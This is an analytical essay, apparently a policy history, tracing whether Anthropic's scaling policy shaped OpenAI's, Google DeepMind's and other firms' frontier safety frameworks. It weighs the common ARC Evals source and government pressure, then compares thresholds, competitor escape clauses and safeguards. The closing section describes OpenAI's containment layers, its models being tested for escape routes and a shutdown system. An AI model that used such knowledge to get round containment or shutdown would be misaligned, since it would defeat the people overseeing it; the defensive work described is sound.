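Mądry spoke publicly about the origins of the framework twice in the fortnight before its release. On 6 December 2023 he told a US Senate forum, in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023), that OpenAI wanted to "double down" on safety because AI development was accelerating across the industry, and that the work was one way of meeting the July commitments. Three days later, in a more relaxed talk to safety researchers, *Preparedness @ OpenAI* (2023), he said that OpenAI already had one team to stop people misusing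 its current products and another to worry about AI systems harming people on their own. Preparedness would fill the gap between them by tracking what bad actors might do with AI as it improved. He also said that the whole company had helped to shape the framework's section on who decides what.

He mentioned neither Anthropic nor RSPs on either occasion. His silence before the senators is weak evidence against Anthropic's influence, because an executive in that setting has good reason to talk about his company's promises to the White House and little reason to advertise a competitor. His silence before the researchers is stronger evidence, since they knew about the RSP and would not have thought less of him for mentioning it. He did tell them that learning from others mattered, but he was talking about how to discover new risks.

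The published framework comes closer to an acknowledgement. In its introduction, OpenAI (2023) recognised other organisations for contributing to action on catastrophic risk, "for example, via publishing Responsible Scaling Policies", and encouraged the rest of the industry to adopt similar approaches. Anthropic was the only major developer that had published such a policy by then, so OpenAI was almost certainly referring to Anthropic, and perhaps also to ARC Evals. OpenAI credited a competitor's work but did not say that it had prompted its own.

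OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document written to satisfy new laws in California and the European Union, names a source more directly. It says that OpenAI's approach draws on the proposal for RSPs "first introduced by METR" and on industry best practices. This supports the view that ARC Evals was the common source. But OpenAI may have preferred to credit a nonprofit instead of a competitor, and Anthropic's policy could be among the unnamed best practices. The statement also describes OpenAI's current approach, so it may have little to do with what OpenAI's staff were reading in the autumn of 2023.

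There is even less evidence for Google DeepMind. Dragan, King and Dafoe explained the framework by saying that the company's future breakthroughs may bring risks beyond those of present models. The company wrote in the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* that "the broader conversation on Responsible Capability Scaling" had informed the document. That label is the British government's, from *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a menu of practices for leading AI companies. Anthropic had also used the label when it welcomed the government's support, so it does not identify one source. It does suggest that by 2024 people at Google DeepMind thought of these policies as a shared project. The April 2026 version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), keeps the wording and changes only the name of the subject under discussion.

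Google DeepMind described the core of responsible capability scaling as identifying dangerous capability levels, detecting when a model reaches them, preparing mitigations in advance and, where appropriate, involving outsiders. Four of ARC Evals' five components have a counterpart in this list. But Anthropic's policy has those features too, so Google DeepMind could have taken them from either one.

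*DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, another post on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers an outside critic's different explanation for the timing. The critic guesses that Google DeepMind rushed the document out to have something ready for the Seoul summit the following week. The post also mentions hearsay that the company's safety team had better and more detailed plans. If that is true, the work had been going on for a while by May 2024, but the rumour doesn't include a starting date.

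No one at OpenAI or Google DeepMind appears to have said publicly whether Anthropic's policy led their company to write a framework or the company would have written one anyway. The only account of what happened inside other companies is still from Amodei, an outsider, who recalls that individuals there used the RSP to push for something similar.

### How much the order is worth

The dates do rule out some explanations. Anthropic cannot have copied a published framework from OpenAI or Google DeepMind, because neither had published one. OpenAI cannot have taken the idea from Google DeepMind's published framework, which came later. The promises made at Seoul cannot explain Anthropic's policy or OpenAI's, because both were already public.

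The order in which the frameworks appeared can't distinguish a leader from the fastest of several companies acting on the same idea, which is another case of the reflection problem. A example with made-up numbers shows how little the order adds. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all worked from ARC Evals' proposal without influencing each other, and each was equally likely to finish first, Anthropic would have come first one time in three. If the other two would only have acted after Anthropic did, it would have come first every time. Anthropic is therefore three times as likely to have finished first if it led than if it didn't, so someone who began by thinking the two explanations equally likely should now put the chance that it led at 75%.

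Assuming that each company was equally likely to be first overstates the evidence for Anthropic's claim, however. Anthropic had Christiano as a trustee and help from ARC Evals in developing its commitments, so it would probably have been first even if it had no influence on the others. If its chance of being first without influencing anyone was two in three, the order makes leadership only one and a half times as likely as the alternative, which raises the probability of leadership from 50% to 60%. Hindsight is also a problem, because one of the three companies had to be first, and if it had been OpenAI, people would now be asking whether OpenAI had led Anthropic.

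The length of the gaps doesn't help much either, since companies working in parallel could also finish three months apart or eight.

### Catalyst or first adopter?

Anthropic's best argument is that it turned an idea into a company policy. ARC Evals could recommend that companies promise to pause, but it had no frontier models and no customers to lose. Anthropic showed that a company with both could make such promises in public, and it gave sympathetic employees elsewhere a finished document to show their managers. OpenAI had known the people at ARC for at least half a year and had been reviewing releases with Microsoft since GPT-4, but it published no framework before Anthropic did. It promised one within 37 days of Anthropic's publication, referring to RSPs to explain its decision, and in December it commended the organisations that had published them. If ARC Evals' ideas were enough to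 persuade OpenAI, it is unclear why they had not done so earlier.

One possible explanation is that ARC Evals didn't have much to propose earlier. METR dates the concept only to 2023, and there is no evidence that ARC was already promoting it when it tested GPT-4. Another possible explanation is the British summit six weeks after the RSP, where OpenAI submitted its plans.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund, two researchers writing for the think tank GovAI, side with Anthropic, saying that many companies modelled their frameworks on the RSP. Neither works for Anthropic, so they are more disinterested than Amodei. But they cite no company or document for the claim, and may be inferring it from what is publicly visible: the order in which the frameworks appeared and their resemblance to the RSP.

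The rival explanation is that the companies shared a source. Anthropic and OpenAI both credit METR, then called ARC Evals, with the idea, and both had worked with its staff. OpenAI's October list of risks included "autonomous replication and adaptation", the term ARC Evals used for its own speciality. ARC Evals designed RSPs as a first step for safety-minded developers in general. It wrote that autumn that it was realistic to hope more than one company would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months, and it may have had reason to expect this because it had consulted several parties. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that frameworks emerged in late 2023 when Anthropic, OpenAI and METR each published a document, and it does not single out a leader.

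Anthropic's example could still have mattered even though the frameworks shared a source. ARC Evals needed some company to go first, and each refusal would have made it much easier for the next developer to decline. OpenAI might have volunteered within months if Anthropic had not. The Deployment Safety Board and the July commitments make that plausible, but the evidence does not show that it would have happened.

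The idea for these frameworks came from ARC Evals. Anthropic probably affected how OpenAI presented its framework and may have led OpenAI to publish it sooner. The claim that OpenAI would otherwise have had no framework is much weaker, because OpenAI already had many of the pieces. There is hardly any evidence that Anthropic's example influenced Google DeepMind more than those of OpenAI, ARC Evals or the British government.

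METR could narrow this down by saying which developers it was consulting before 19 September 2023 and what those developers told it. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already agreed to write frameworks, Anthropic merely published first. If they had rejected the proposal and changed their minds after seeing the RSP, Anthropic's claim that they followed its example would be about as strong as such a claim can be.

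## How much did government pressure do?

In September 2023, the same month Anthropic published its policy, the British technology secretary asked leading AI companies to set out their safety policies before the summit at Bletchley Park. In its reply, OpenAI described its plans for a framework. It could have been responding to Anthropic, to the British government or to both. Companies that adopted frameworks later had even more encouragement from governments.

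### What governments asked for

| Step | What governments wanted | From whom | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Model testing, information sharing, security, a channel for reporting flaws, labels for AI-generated material, safety research | Leading developers, including OpenAI | Voluntary |
| British request, September 2023 | A published policy covering nine areas of safety | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Voluntary |
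| Bletchley testing agreement, November 2023 | Government tests of new models before and after release | The same seven companies and Mistral AI | Voluntary |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | A published safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025 | Sixteen companies, later twenty | Voluntary |
| EU Code of Practice | Measurable tiers of risk, defined by what models can do | Companies that sign it | Optional to sign, but the EU's AI Act behind it is binding |
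| California's SB 53 | A published framework that the company follows | Large frontier developers | Binding law |
| New York's RAISE Act | A published framework for catastrophic risks | Frontier developers | Binding law |

The White House commitments can't explain the frameworks on their own, because a company could keep every one of those promises without saying which capabilities would make it stop. The UK Government's guidance for the Bletchley summit covered nine areas, six of them taken from the July commitments. The three additions were monitoring for misuse, controls on training data, and "responsible capability scaling", the official name for if-then commitments. If-then commitments therefore joined the official agenda between July and October 2023.

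The Bletchley testing agreement covered access to models. It involved government agencies in ten countries and the European Union, according to *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*, by the law firm Pinsent Masons. A company could let officials test its models without promising any particular response to the results.

The laws came too late to explain most of the frameworks, but they limited what a company could refuse to do. Under SB 53, as METR quotes it, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that explains how it sets thresholds for catastrophic risk. A company that signs the European code must define at least one risk tier that its model has not yet reached, so that it decides what counts as dangerous before the danger arises.

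OpenAI and Anthropic both document their legal obligations separately from their voluntary promises. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to show how it meets the Californian and European rules, while its older Preparedness Framework also covers internal practices that go beyond current law. Anthropic likewise uses separate documents for any legal requirements that its RSP doesn't cover. Neither company would need two sets of documents if lawmakers had simply copied the voluntary frameworks into law.

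### Seven answers to one request

The British government's request of 2023 is the closest this history comes to a controlled comparison. Seven companies received the same request and answered it by 27 October. By then they could all read Anthropic's policy, which was five weeks old. Since the government put the same pressure on each company, differences between their answers must have come from the companies themselves.

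The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* explained that, under responsible capability scaling, a company would state in advance which risks it would monitor, whom it would notify if it found them, and how dangerous a model would have to become before it slowed or paused its work. The more detailed accompanying guidance suggested, for example, that a company warn customers they could lose access to a model, so that a pause would not catch them unprepared. But the government presented these measures as options and said it was not mandating any particular combination.

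Anthropic submitted its finished RSP. Amodei later told the summit that the policy had taken up part of his time for three months, so the company must have started work on it before Donelan's request.

OpenAI submitted a plan for a framework that would provide "a spectrum of actions" against catastrophe, but it did not yet specify those actions. It objected to the name "Responsible Scaling Policy", arguing that capability can grow without scale. The two companies did differ in emphasis here, although Anthropic's measure of effective compute also accounted for better methods.

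Most of OpenAI's submission was a progress report on its promises to the White House. Since July, OpenAI had published an account of the risks of its image generator DALL·E 3 and started a working group through which AI companies could confidentially warn each other about dangerous capabilities. Government requests seem to have influenced OpenAI, at least on the subjects governments had raised.

Google DeepMind's answer, the most revealing about origins, outlined a process for placing each new model in a risk category before training, based on how similar models had performed and with a margin for error. During training, staff would check that the model was not turning out much more capable than expected. After training, the safeguards for its category would apply unless a committee of experts agreed to relax them. The company wrote that the process "would function" this way, so it was probably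 still a proposal. The company did not say which capabilities would trigger which safeguards.

This outline shows that Google DeepMind was working on something like a safety framework nearly seven months before it published one. The design also differs from Anthropic's, which relied on testing a model at intervals as it grew. The submission is some evidence that Google DeepMind had begun independently, because it would otherwise have had only five weeks to read the RSP, reject its approach and develop an alternative.

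The other four companies offered much less. Microsoft largely left the question of capability thresholds to OpenAI, whose models it used. Amazon and Inflection described their commitment to safety in general terms. Meta reported that it had tested its Llama models extensively and protected the weights of unreleased ones, but it did not promise to withhold the weights of a model that proved too dangerous. That omission is serious because Meta gives its weights away and can't recall them afterwards.

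According to *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024), researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence compared the submissions at the time and judged Anthropic's the best on responsible capability scaling.

The same government request produced one complete policy, two outlines and four answers without any thresholds. Neither a polite request from a government nor Anthropic's example was enough to make a company write a framework. The companies that responded best already had staff who worried about catastrophic risk, as OpenAI's testing of GPT-4 shows. This fits the explanation that companies acted similarly because they were already similar.

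It also means that OpenAI fails the test of moving without government pressure. The previous section left open how OpenAI managed to announce a team and a plan within 37 days of Anthropic's launch. A simple explanation is that it needed something to submit in response to the British request. But it could have sent a general statement, as Amazon did, without consequence. It published the full framework 52 days after the British deadline, when the summit was over and no government was waiting for it.

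### Before and after Seoul

On 21 May 2024 the UK government announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the next request by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the summit in Seoul. Those that had not already published a safety framework would do so by the Paris summit the following February. ITPro reported in *Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, and Google just promised to halt AI development* that the companies also agreed to assess risks before and during training as well as at release, and might have to abandon models they could not make safe.

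Three of the sixteen (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) already had detailed policies, although Google DeepMind had published its policy only four days earlier. By December 2025, METR's list of published frameworks included seven of the other thirteen: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI. It also included Magic and NVIDIA, which were not among the original sixteen.

| Original Seoul signatories | Number | Companies |
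|---|---|---|
| Framework before the summit | 3 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Framework after the summit, by December 2025 | 7 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI |
| Not on METR's list in December 2025 | 6 | IBM, Inflection, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

Two of the fifteen other signatories followed Anthropic in the eight months before the Seoul summit, and seven of the remaining thirteen followed in the nineteen months after it. The second period was more than twice as long, so the raw totals somewhat overstate the summit's effect.

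Adoption slowed after the deadline, which is better evidence that the deadline mattered. METR's earlier list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, already included eleven of the twelve companies, at a time when xAI's framework was still a draft and OpenAI was still using its beta version of December 2023. By December 2025, OpenAI had moved on to a second version, and NVIDIA was the only new company. If companies had been following an example at their own pace, they would probably have kept joining gradually. A burst followed by almost no additions looks more like the effect of a deadline, although the two lists don't show how many companies published in the last few weeks before Paris.

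Amazon, Meta and Microsoft provide the clearest evidence that government pressure mattered. Anthropic's policy had been public since September 2023, but none of the three set thresholds of its own when answering the British request that October. They published frameworks after signing a promise with a deadline. Anthropic's example was available throughout, so it can't by itself explain the change.

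Other things had also changed by 2025. These companies could copy from several finished frameworks, and the models they were building were more capable. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies may also have made a framework seem normal for a large developer, which would be an indirect effect of Anthropic's example if Anthropic had influenced those two. But the promise at Seoul is the simplest explanation, and it covers all three companies.

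The six that missed the deadline show how weak the pressure was. IBM only summarised its existing practices for governing AI. Samsung published a safety framework for AI that runs on its devices, which METR did not count. Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had published nothing when METR made its earlier list. The commitments contained no penalty for falling short, and nobody had the power to inspect the frameworks that were published. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, tried to find out whether companies had put their frameworks into practice. Its best rating relied on the companies' own answers to a survey, and it could not tell whether some companies had followed through.

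Even so, the promise led about half of the companies that had not yet kept it to do so, although there was no penalty for breaking it. The governments at Seoul had gathered the companies in public and put their names on one list, so anyone could easily see who had not delivered.

### Did Anthropic lead through governments?

Anthropic's defenders can reply that the company was partly responsible for the government pressure. If officials took the idea for their requests from the RSP, then Amazon and Meta were following Anthropic without knowing it. In the announcement reproduced in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic said it hoped the policy would provide "useful inspiration to policymakers", whom it mentioned before other companies.

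There is some evidence that Anthropic's policy influenced the British guidance. If-then commitments were not on the July list but were on the October one, and Anthropic published its policy in between. Officials also suggested that companies set thresholds deliberately low to avoid overshooting them, as Anthropic had done with its safety margin, and have their boards approve the policy, as Anthropic's board had. They shared the document before publication with the companies that were submitting policies, so Anthropic had a chance to comment.

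Officials said in their press release that several companies were already putting responsible capability scaling into action, but Anthropic was the only major developer that had published such a policy. Either officials relied heavily on Anthropic's example and exaggerated how many companies were doing this, or they knew about unpublished work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which would mean that other companies had started before the government asked them to publish.

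The timing is less favourable to Anthropic. In the RSP, on 19 September, the company described its commitments as in the spirit of emerging government policy. A week later, ARC Evals cited Donelan's discussion of responsible scaling. British officials were therefore considering similar ideas before they had much time to study Anthropic's finished policy, although Anthropic may have spoken to them while writing it.

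UK officials could have learned about if-then commitments directly from the Alignment Research Center, where the idea of RSPs originated. In the guidance's acknowledgements, the UK Government thanked the center for its help, along with the Centre for the Governance of AI, the RAND Corporation and several other research bodies. It did not thank any AI company.

The guidance also differed from the RSP. Anderson-Samways and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, compared the two on seven practices they considered essential. They praised Anthropic's promise to pause but found that the government had asked for more in several places. The government wanted companies to tell the authorities when a model reached a threshold, and again before releasing it. Anthropic's policy mentioned consulting governments only if the company was about to suspend its own restrictions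 in an emergency. Anthropic also put off outside verification of its test results until ASL-4, one level later than the think tank wanted.

The government and Anthropic differed most over how much risk is acceptable. The government suggested that companies set thresholds at the level of risk they would refuse to accept. Anthropic's provisional definition of ASL-4 included models that had become the main source of danger in a field such as biological weapons. The think tank took this to mean that AI would be adding as much risk as everything else combined. It cited research that put the existing risk of a biological catastrophe at around 1 in 100 a year. For accidents that kill a thousand people or more, other industries tolerate a yearly risk of at most 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion. Under Anthropic's definition, a model could therefore add about a hundred times the most lenient of these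 limits before it counted as ASL-4. The researchers stressed that these figures are rough. Still, if officials had simply copied Anthropic, they would probably have copied its way of measuring danger too.

Anthropic and the British government most likely both drew on ARC Evals and knew of each other's work. Anthropic's own contribution was to show officials that a company would sign up to such a policy. That may have mattered more at Seoul than at Bletchley, because by the Seoul summit three of the sixteen companies already had frameworks, which made it easier to ask the rest for one.

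Anthropic claims only that the principles behind the voluntary standards helped to inform the later rules in California, New York and Europe. The European requirement to define a tier that no model has reached resembles Anthropic's promise to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model. But around ten companies had frameworks when officials settled on these rules, and Anthropic quotes no legislator or official on where the wording came from. Early drafts, or letters between the companies and the people writing the rules, could show how much Anthropic influenced them.

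Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea of RSPs in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He argues that policymakers care enormously about whether a practice is feasible and find it much easier to require something companies already do. Anthropic could plausibly have influenced the law this way, but so could OpenAI, Google DeepMind and every other company that published a framework. A developer that obeys SB 53 is also not following anyone's example, because it has no choice.

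### Did voluntary frameworks delay regulation?

Some critics think the frameworks made governments do less. In 2023, some people who worried about catastrophic risk wanted governments to limit AI development directly, for example by capping the computing power a company could use to train a model. Others wanted to develop tests for dangerous capabilities and persuade companies to make commitments based on the results. One critic of RSPs estimates that about 60% of the talent and money in AI safety moved to the second approach, and believes it would have been better used on the first.

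The estimate is only an impression, and a METR staff member has disputed part of it. She said that only two or three of METR's current employees had left full-time technical AI safety work to join. The critic replied with a list of colleagues who had been in the field for years and would probably have been doing something related. The two were counting different things, and neither measured how much political campaigning had lost, which is what the charge is about.

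Critics also worry that a developer with an impressive safety policy can tell lawmakers the industry is already dealing with the problem. Some of these critics admired much of the RSP but objected to Anthropic's accompanying statements, which made supporters of a pause sound extreme. Amodei's remark at Bletchley that RSPs were a prototype for regulation, not a substitute for it, partly satisfied them.

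Some tasks are beyond even the best company policy. *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reviewed the British request and listed priorities that the request did not address. One was a government plan in case nobody can make a dangerous kind of model safe before it becomes widely available. The post also suggested having independent actuaries assess the risks to help determine which developers may keep operating.

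Karnofsky replies that there was no stricter regulation for the frameworks to delay. He says he saw almost no political appetite for limiting the size of training runs, and more momentum behind rules based on testing and company frameworks. Support for slowing AI down when safety requires it turned out much weaker than he had hoped. He admits that this makes some of the founding hopes for RSPs look untenable, but he thinks it is an even stronger argument against campaigns for an immediate pause. On this view, the critics' preferred strategy would also have failed, without producing any lasting results.

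He has an interest in this conclusion, since he helped invent RSPs and now works for Anthropic. He also treats political will as something companies must accept, whereas his critics think companies help create it. Lawmakers who hear from a leading developer that a pause is unrealistic are less likely to propose one. If Anthropic had spent those years telling the public that a pause was possible and desirable, more people might have supported one.

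Karnofsky also says that no government has come close to requiring ambitious safeguards or pauses. One reader objected that the European code already does something like this, because signatories may proceed with a model only if its risks "are determined to be acceptable". This goes beyond a duty to publish, and the method for deciding what is acceptable looks much like a company safety framework. If so, Europe took the voluntary model further than Karnofsky acknowledges, which also complicates the critics' case.

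In the United States, neither strategy has produced a strict national law. Anthropic conceded in February 2026 that federal discussion of AI safety had yet to gain meaningful traction. The frameworks influenced, or at least anticipated, what legislators in California and New York asked for. There is little sign that they made stricter federal rules more likely, which was one of the main reasons for having them.

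## Did rivals copy the substance or only the form?

The frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind began with the same basic structure. When METR first compared them in August 2024, each developer had named capabilities that would call for stronger protection, promised to guard its model weights against increasingly sophisticated thieves, and stated conditions under which it would stop. Each also planned to test its models thoroughly enough to reveal their full abilities. ARC Evals had asked for most of this in September 2023, so the common structure is weak evidence of who copied whom. The structure is also easy to copy, and how much a framework burdens the company that adopts it depends on the details, such as how dangerous a model must be before the rules apply and how good the protection then has to be.

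### The first versions

| | Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy 1.0 (19 September 2023) | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework, beta (18 December 2023) | Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework 1.0 (17 May 2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Catastrophic misuse, worked out mainly for biological weapons; models that copy themselves | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, self-replication, persuasion | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomy, automated AI research |
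| Capability thresholds | ASL-3 defined, ASL-4 promised | A score from low to critical for each risk | A dangerous level of capability for each risk |
| Safeguards required | Experts must spend many dozens of hours trying to get weapons help, and fail | Restrictions that depend on the score | Mitigations prepared before a model reaches the level |
| Security against theft | ASL-3 measures in place before training continues | Stronger protection of weights as capability grows | Stronger protection of weights as capability grows |
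| Conditions for stopping | Pause scaling and/or delay deployment | Scores at which OpenAI holds a model back | Conditions for halting deployment and development |
| Outside checks | Outside verification of tests from ASL-4 | An intention to explore outside oversight | Outsiders involved where appropriate |

Anthropic was the most specific about procedure, at least for biology, but OpenAI covered more dangers, including cyberattacks and persuasion, and scored each one separately. Anthropic assigned each model a single safety level, so one dangerous ability could move the whole model up to ASL-3. OpenAI's design is more flexible because it lets the company rate a model harmless in biology but dangerous in cybersecurity, while Anthropic's is harder to game because nobody has to decide which protections belong to which danger.

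On outside checks, the three companies were about equally weak. None gave an outsider the power to overrule it.

### How the texts grew apart

All three companies expected to revise their frameworks. Before writing its own, OpenAI told the British government that it would keep updating its assessment of the risks. In a progress report for the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) called the framework "a living document". By the end of 2025, all three frameworks looked quite different. The table compares those versions with the document OpenAI published in November 2026. Anthropic replaced its version in February 2026, and Google DeepMind revised its own again that April.

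| | Anthropic: RSP 2.2 (May 2025) | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework 2.0 and 3.0 (2025) | OpenAI: Managing frontier AI risk (18 November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research; cyber operations | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | The same four kinds of weapon; cyberattacks; manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | Misuse by people, and misbehaviour by the model itself |
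| Capability thresholds | Two for weapons, two for AI research, none yet for cyber | High and Critical for each risk | "Critical Capability Levels" | Stages of a model's life in place of capability levels |
| Safeguards required | Must withstand persistent attempts at misuse | Must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | A safety case that a company body approves | Alignment, containment, blocking and monitoring |
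| Security against theft | Protection from attackers other than states, at ASL-3 | "Appropriate security controls" from High upwards | Levels on a scale by the research body RAND | Investigation of users who try to copy a model through its answers |
| Conditions for stopping | No further training or deployment without the required safeguards | No release at High, and no development at Critical, without safeguards | Deployment or development might pause | Pause training or delay release if the evidence falls short |
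| Outside checks | Must seek feedback from outside experts | Consults outside experts; a board committee oversees decisions | May bring in experts where its own staff lack the knowledge | Third parties test the most capable models before release |

The companies disagree most openly about persuasion. OpenAI tracked it in 2023 but dropped it from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, leaving it to other policies. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its framework. Anthropic left persuasion out of its commitments because it thought the danger was not yet understood well enough. Given these differences, the three companies are unlikely to have merely copied each other.

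OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, written for regulators in May 2026, covers manipulation again. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand. The framework counts a risk as severe if a single incident could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets the threshold at thousands of deaths, as Anthropic's policy did in 2023. The two companies' own definitions are therefore closer to each other than to the one OpenAI wrote for regulators.

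The companies also differ, though less visibly, over when training has to stop. Anthropic's 2025 rules barred further training of a model that crossed the lower weapons threshold until its safeguards were ready. At the comparable point, OpenAI required security controls during development and full safeguards only before release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires full safeguards during development once a model reaches Critical, whether or not the company plans to release it. That promise is firm, but it takes effect a step later than Anthropic's. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework is the loosest of the three, since it only raised the possibility of a pause.

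None of the companies has made its safeguards easy for an outsider to check. To "sufficiently minimize" a risk and to make a model robust to jailbreaks are goals, and neither phrase specifies what the company will build or how much failure it will accept. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, but the company's leadership can reject its advice. Anthropic went first, and its phrase about persistent attempts is also vague, so vagueness is weak evidence that its rivals copied only the form.

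### Biological weapons in three texts

All three companies worry about a model that helps an amateur build a biological weapon, and the definitions METR quotes look interchangeable at first:

- **Anthropic (CBRN-3):** The model can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and deploy it.
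- **OpenAI (High):** The model gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, meaning anyone with "a basic relevant technical background", and this enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat.
- **Google DeepMind (CBRN uplift level 1):** The model helps people with low to medium resources in a set of reference scenarios, and the help adds expected harm "at severe scale".

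Suppose a model could teach a biology graduate to grow a dangerous pathogen but couldn't help them spread it. That model would cross OpenAI's threshold, which mentions only creating the threat. It might not cross Anthropic's, which also requires that the graduate be able to deploy the weapon. Google DeepMind would need to estimate how many people would manage to spread the pathogen without the model's help.

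OpenAI also specifies a baseline for comparison, the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. If, to use invented numbers, those tools take a novice 10% of the way to a weapon, last year's model 50% and a new model 55%, then the new model adds 45 percentage points over the 2021 tools but only five over last year's model. A developer that compared each model only with the previous one could approve one small increase after another. Google DeepMind similarly uses a world without generative AI as its baseline. Anthropic compared models with search engines and textbooks in 2023, but did not specify a baseline in its 2025 threshold.

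Google DeepMind instead measures expected harm, which is how bad an attack would be multiplied by how likely it is. If the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people rises from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, expected deaths rise from 10 a year to 30. Expected harm is closer to what the public cares about than whether a student can follow a protocol. But it also depends on how many people want to commit such an attack, which no test of a model can measure, so two honest analysts could disagree about whether the same model crosses the threshold.

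The definitions differ more for more capable models. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can carry out the whole engineering process without human intervention. Anthropic's CBRN-4 threshold covers substantial help to a moderately resourced national weapons programme, whether by designing new weapons or by greatly speeding up existing work. A model that only made a government's existing programme much faster would cross Anthropic's threshold but could stay below OpenAI's. A model that ran an entire laboratory process for a known pathogen by itself would cross OpenAI's, but would cross Anthropic's only if it gave a state substantial help.

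The companies also differ in what they require after a model crosses a threshold. In 2025 Anthropic required protection against theft by non-state actors at the lower threshold and had not finished defining the safeguards for the higher one. For a model with dangerous knowledge of weapons, Google DeepMind pointed to the second level of RAND's security scale. OpenAI referred more generally to controls and safeguards. OpenAI explains that it concentrates on biology and chemistry because much of the relevant knowledge about nuclear weapons is secret, so it can't fully study that danger outside a classified setting. A company that copied without thinking would be unlikely to give such a reason for leaving something out.

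Anthropic's and OpenAI's phrases about a basic technical background are so similar that one company may have borrowed from the other, or both may have consulted the same biosecurity experts. Even if OpenAI borrowed the phrase, it changed the baseline, the weapons covered and what the attacker has to achieve.

### Exceptions for reckless competitors

ARC Evals had proposed a competitor clause from the start, and Anthropic's first version covered only extreme emergencies, such as a reckless rogue state.

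By May 2025 a footnote in the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its own required safeguards if another frontier developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. The stated reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". If it did so, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall danger from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

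In 2023 Anthropic refused to treat other companies' language models as background risk when it judged its own. The footnote does count them, so if a competitor has already made the world dangerous, Anthropic's contribution to the danger looks small by comparison.

OpenAI added its own competitor clause in April 2025. Under it, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones, and it promises to announce any such change. The clause is narrower than Anthropic's in one respect, because it requires an actual release, whereas Anthropic could act on a forecast that a rival was about to cross a threshold.

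Google DeepMind went further than either. In 2025 it made parts of its framework depend on other developers adopting similar measures, without making clear which parts it would carry out regardless. In the framework's first version, a year earlier, the company had presented itself as acting first and hoping others would follow. In public goods game terms, it changed from a leader into a player who contributes only if the others do.

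Anthropic had its broader exception before OpenAI and Google DeepMind had theirs, so they may well have taken the idea from Anthropic. If they did, Anthropic's example spread a weakness along with the safeguards. But the idea could again have come from ARC Evals' original proposal, and a company could easily see the appeal of an escape clause without an example to follow.

The clauses also let one company's weaker safeguards justify another's. If a smaller developer released a dangerous model with poor safeguards, OpenAI could lower its own in response. Anthropic would then face a second, larger competitor without equivalent protection, and would have a stronger case for lowering its standards. One careless release could weaken safeguards across the industry even if every other company followed its policy exactly. ARC Evals' worry about reckless developers taking the lead is a reason to have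 such clauses, but only if the conditions for using them are strict, and Anthropic loosened its conditions between 2023 and 2025.

### OpenAI's framework of November 2026

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, departs furthest from Anthropic's original design. If-then commitments tie safeguards to a model's capabilities, but OpenAI now also ties them to the stage the model has reached. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), the stages are research, internal use and public release, and a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next one.

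During research, OpenAI relies on containment and monitoring because it thinks alignment (training a model to behave as its developers intend) can't yet prevent harm on its own. It trains models without internet access, behind three barriers: a sandbox that limits what the model may do, a virtual machine that separates the work from the underlying computer, and a boundary around the whole network. Teams of its strongest models look for a way out. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the system alerts security staff and automatically stops the work.

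OpenAI also built a central system, called Control Room, that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The delay comes from stored permission checks, and the company is trying to reduce it to zero. The shutdown happens on the machines that run the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function. If Control Room fails, output from frontier research models also stops.

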